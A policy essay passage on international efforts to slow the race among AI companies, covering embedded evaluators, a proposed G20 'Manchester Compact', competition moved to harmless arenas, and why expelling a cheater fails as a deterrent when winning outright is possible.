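Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Using several organisations makes it harder for Anthropic to influence the result. Unlike an athlete subject to drug testing, though, Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

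Britain wants governments to agree on similar checks. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
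- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, asked whether companies would accept these principles, given Anthropic's redactions. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from talks with the companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene.

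The compact could reach further than the White House Accord because the G20 includes both the United States and China. But Burnham's announcement contains no speed limit or penalties, and Britain's AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards it will propose. The G20 also works by consensus, so any member could block a strict rule, and it has no court to stop members from ignoring a weak one.

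### Moving the rivalry to a harmless arena

A more ambitious hope is for rivals to satisfy their urge to compete somewhere else. In his 1910 essay *The Moral Equivalent of War*, the American philosopher William James proposed conscripting young people for hard work in mines, on fishing boats and on roads. He thought this would give them the pride and discipline that others sought in armies. For AI rivals, the new arena might be sport, space exploration or a contest to cure diseases.

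The hope depends on three assumptions: the rivals want rank rather than security or profit, the new arena would give them comparable rank, and competing there would replace the race rather than add to it.

Rank is clearly part of the motive, as the language of "global dominance" suggests. But dominance also brings security, and the companies have a great deal of money at stake. Basu reports that Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. A defender of the hope can reply that if rank accounts for part of the race, removing that motive should still help.

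Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to each of two equal rivals, with 30 coming from rank and the rest from money and security. If a new arena took over all of the rank value, each rival would spend 17.5 on the AI race instead of 25, and 7.5 on the new arena. If the AI race kept its rank value and the new arena offered another 30, each would still spend 25 on the AI race, and 7.5 on the new arena as well.

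Harmless arenas can confer rank that governments value. East Germany, with about 17 million people, invested so heavily in sport that it won more gold medals than the United States at the 1976 Olympics. But achievements often impress people because they reveal useful power. The Moon landing was prestigious partly because it showed that the country could build excellent missiles. Similarly, OpenAI and Google announced in 2025 that their models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That contest is harmless, but a company does well in it by building more capable AI.

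The weakest premise is that a new arena would replace the race. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for Olympic medals from 1952 and raced to the Moon in the 1960s. Over roughly the same period, their nuclear stockpiles grew from about 1,000 warheads to more than 60,000 in 1986. This one case can't rule out that they would have built even more without these outlets.

The political scientist Andrew Bertoli made a better comparison, between countries that narrowly qualified for the football World Cup and countries that narrowly missed out. The two groups should have been similar beforehand, but those that qualified behaved more aggressively towards other countries afterwards. This suggests that sport can stir up national rivalry as well as provide an outlet for it, although AI companies may not behave like football fans.

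Amodei writes that Anthropic tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Companies could win real prestige this way, and the competition may well have improved safety. But Anthropic meanwhile kept building more capable models, and by September 2026 Amodei had concluded that the industry also needed to slow down.

A new arena is more likely to replace the race if it takes resources away from the race. A chip used to search for new drugs can't train a larger model at the same time, and a researcher who joins a medical project has less time to improve AI in general. But a rich company can buy more chips and hire more people. Only a limit on its spending on capabilities would force it to choose between the two, so this proposal needs the same cap and inspectors as the others.

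### When expulsion is no threat

A sports league can punish a cheat who wants to play next season. A company that expects to win the AI race outright may be harder to punish because it may not need to compete again.

Suppose that staying in an agreement to slow down is worth 100 to a company, while winning outright is worth 1,000. If the company breaks the agreement and fails to win, the others expel it and it gets nothing. It then gains by cheating whenever its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. A fine might deter it, but a company that wins may be too powerful for anyone to collect the money. If the fine can be collected only when the company fails, a fine of 500 raises the threshold to 40 per cent. Deterring a company with an 80 per cent chance of winning would take a fine of 3,500, which may be more than the company could pay.

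Enforcement therefore has to stop a cheater before it wins. A government can do that to a company within its borders by getting a court order, cutting off the electricity to a data centre or seizing the chips. The main obstacle is that a government afraid of a foreign rival may prefer to let its own company cheat.

No comparable authority stands above governments. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries could not threaten to expel it from a treaty it had already left. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

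They did have more than three years' warning between the withdrawal and the test. An AI agreement could provide a warning too, if a country had to send inspectors away before it could start racing. The other countries could then resume their own research or stop selling it chips. Whether this would be enough depends on how quickly they reacted and how far ahead the country was when it left. It would also still have the chips it had already bought. If it knew the best training methods, about 32,000 H100s would let it train a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases within three months.
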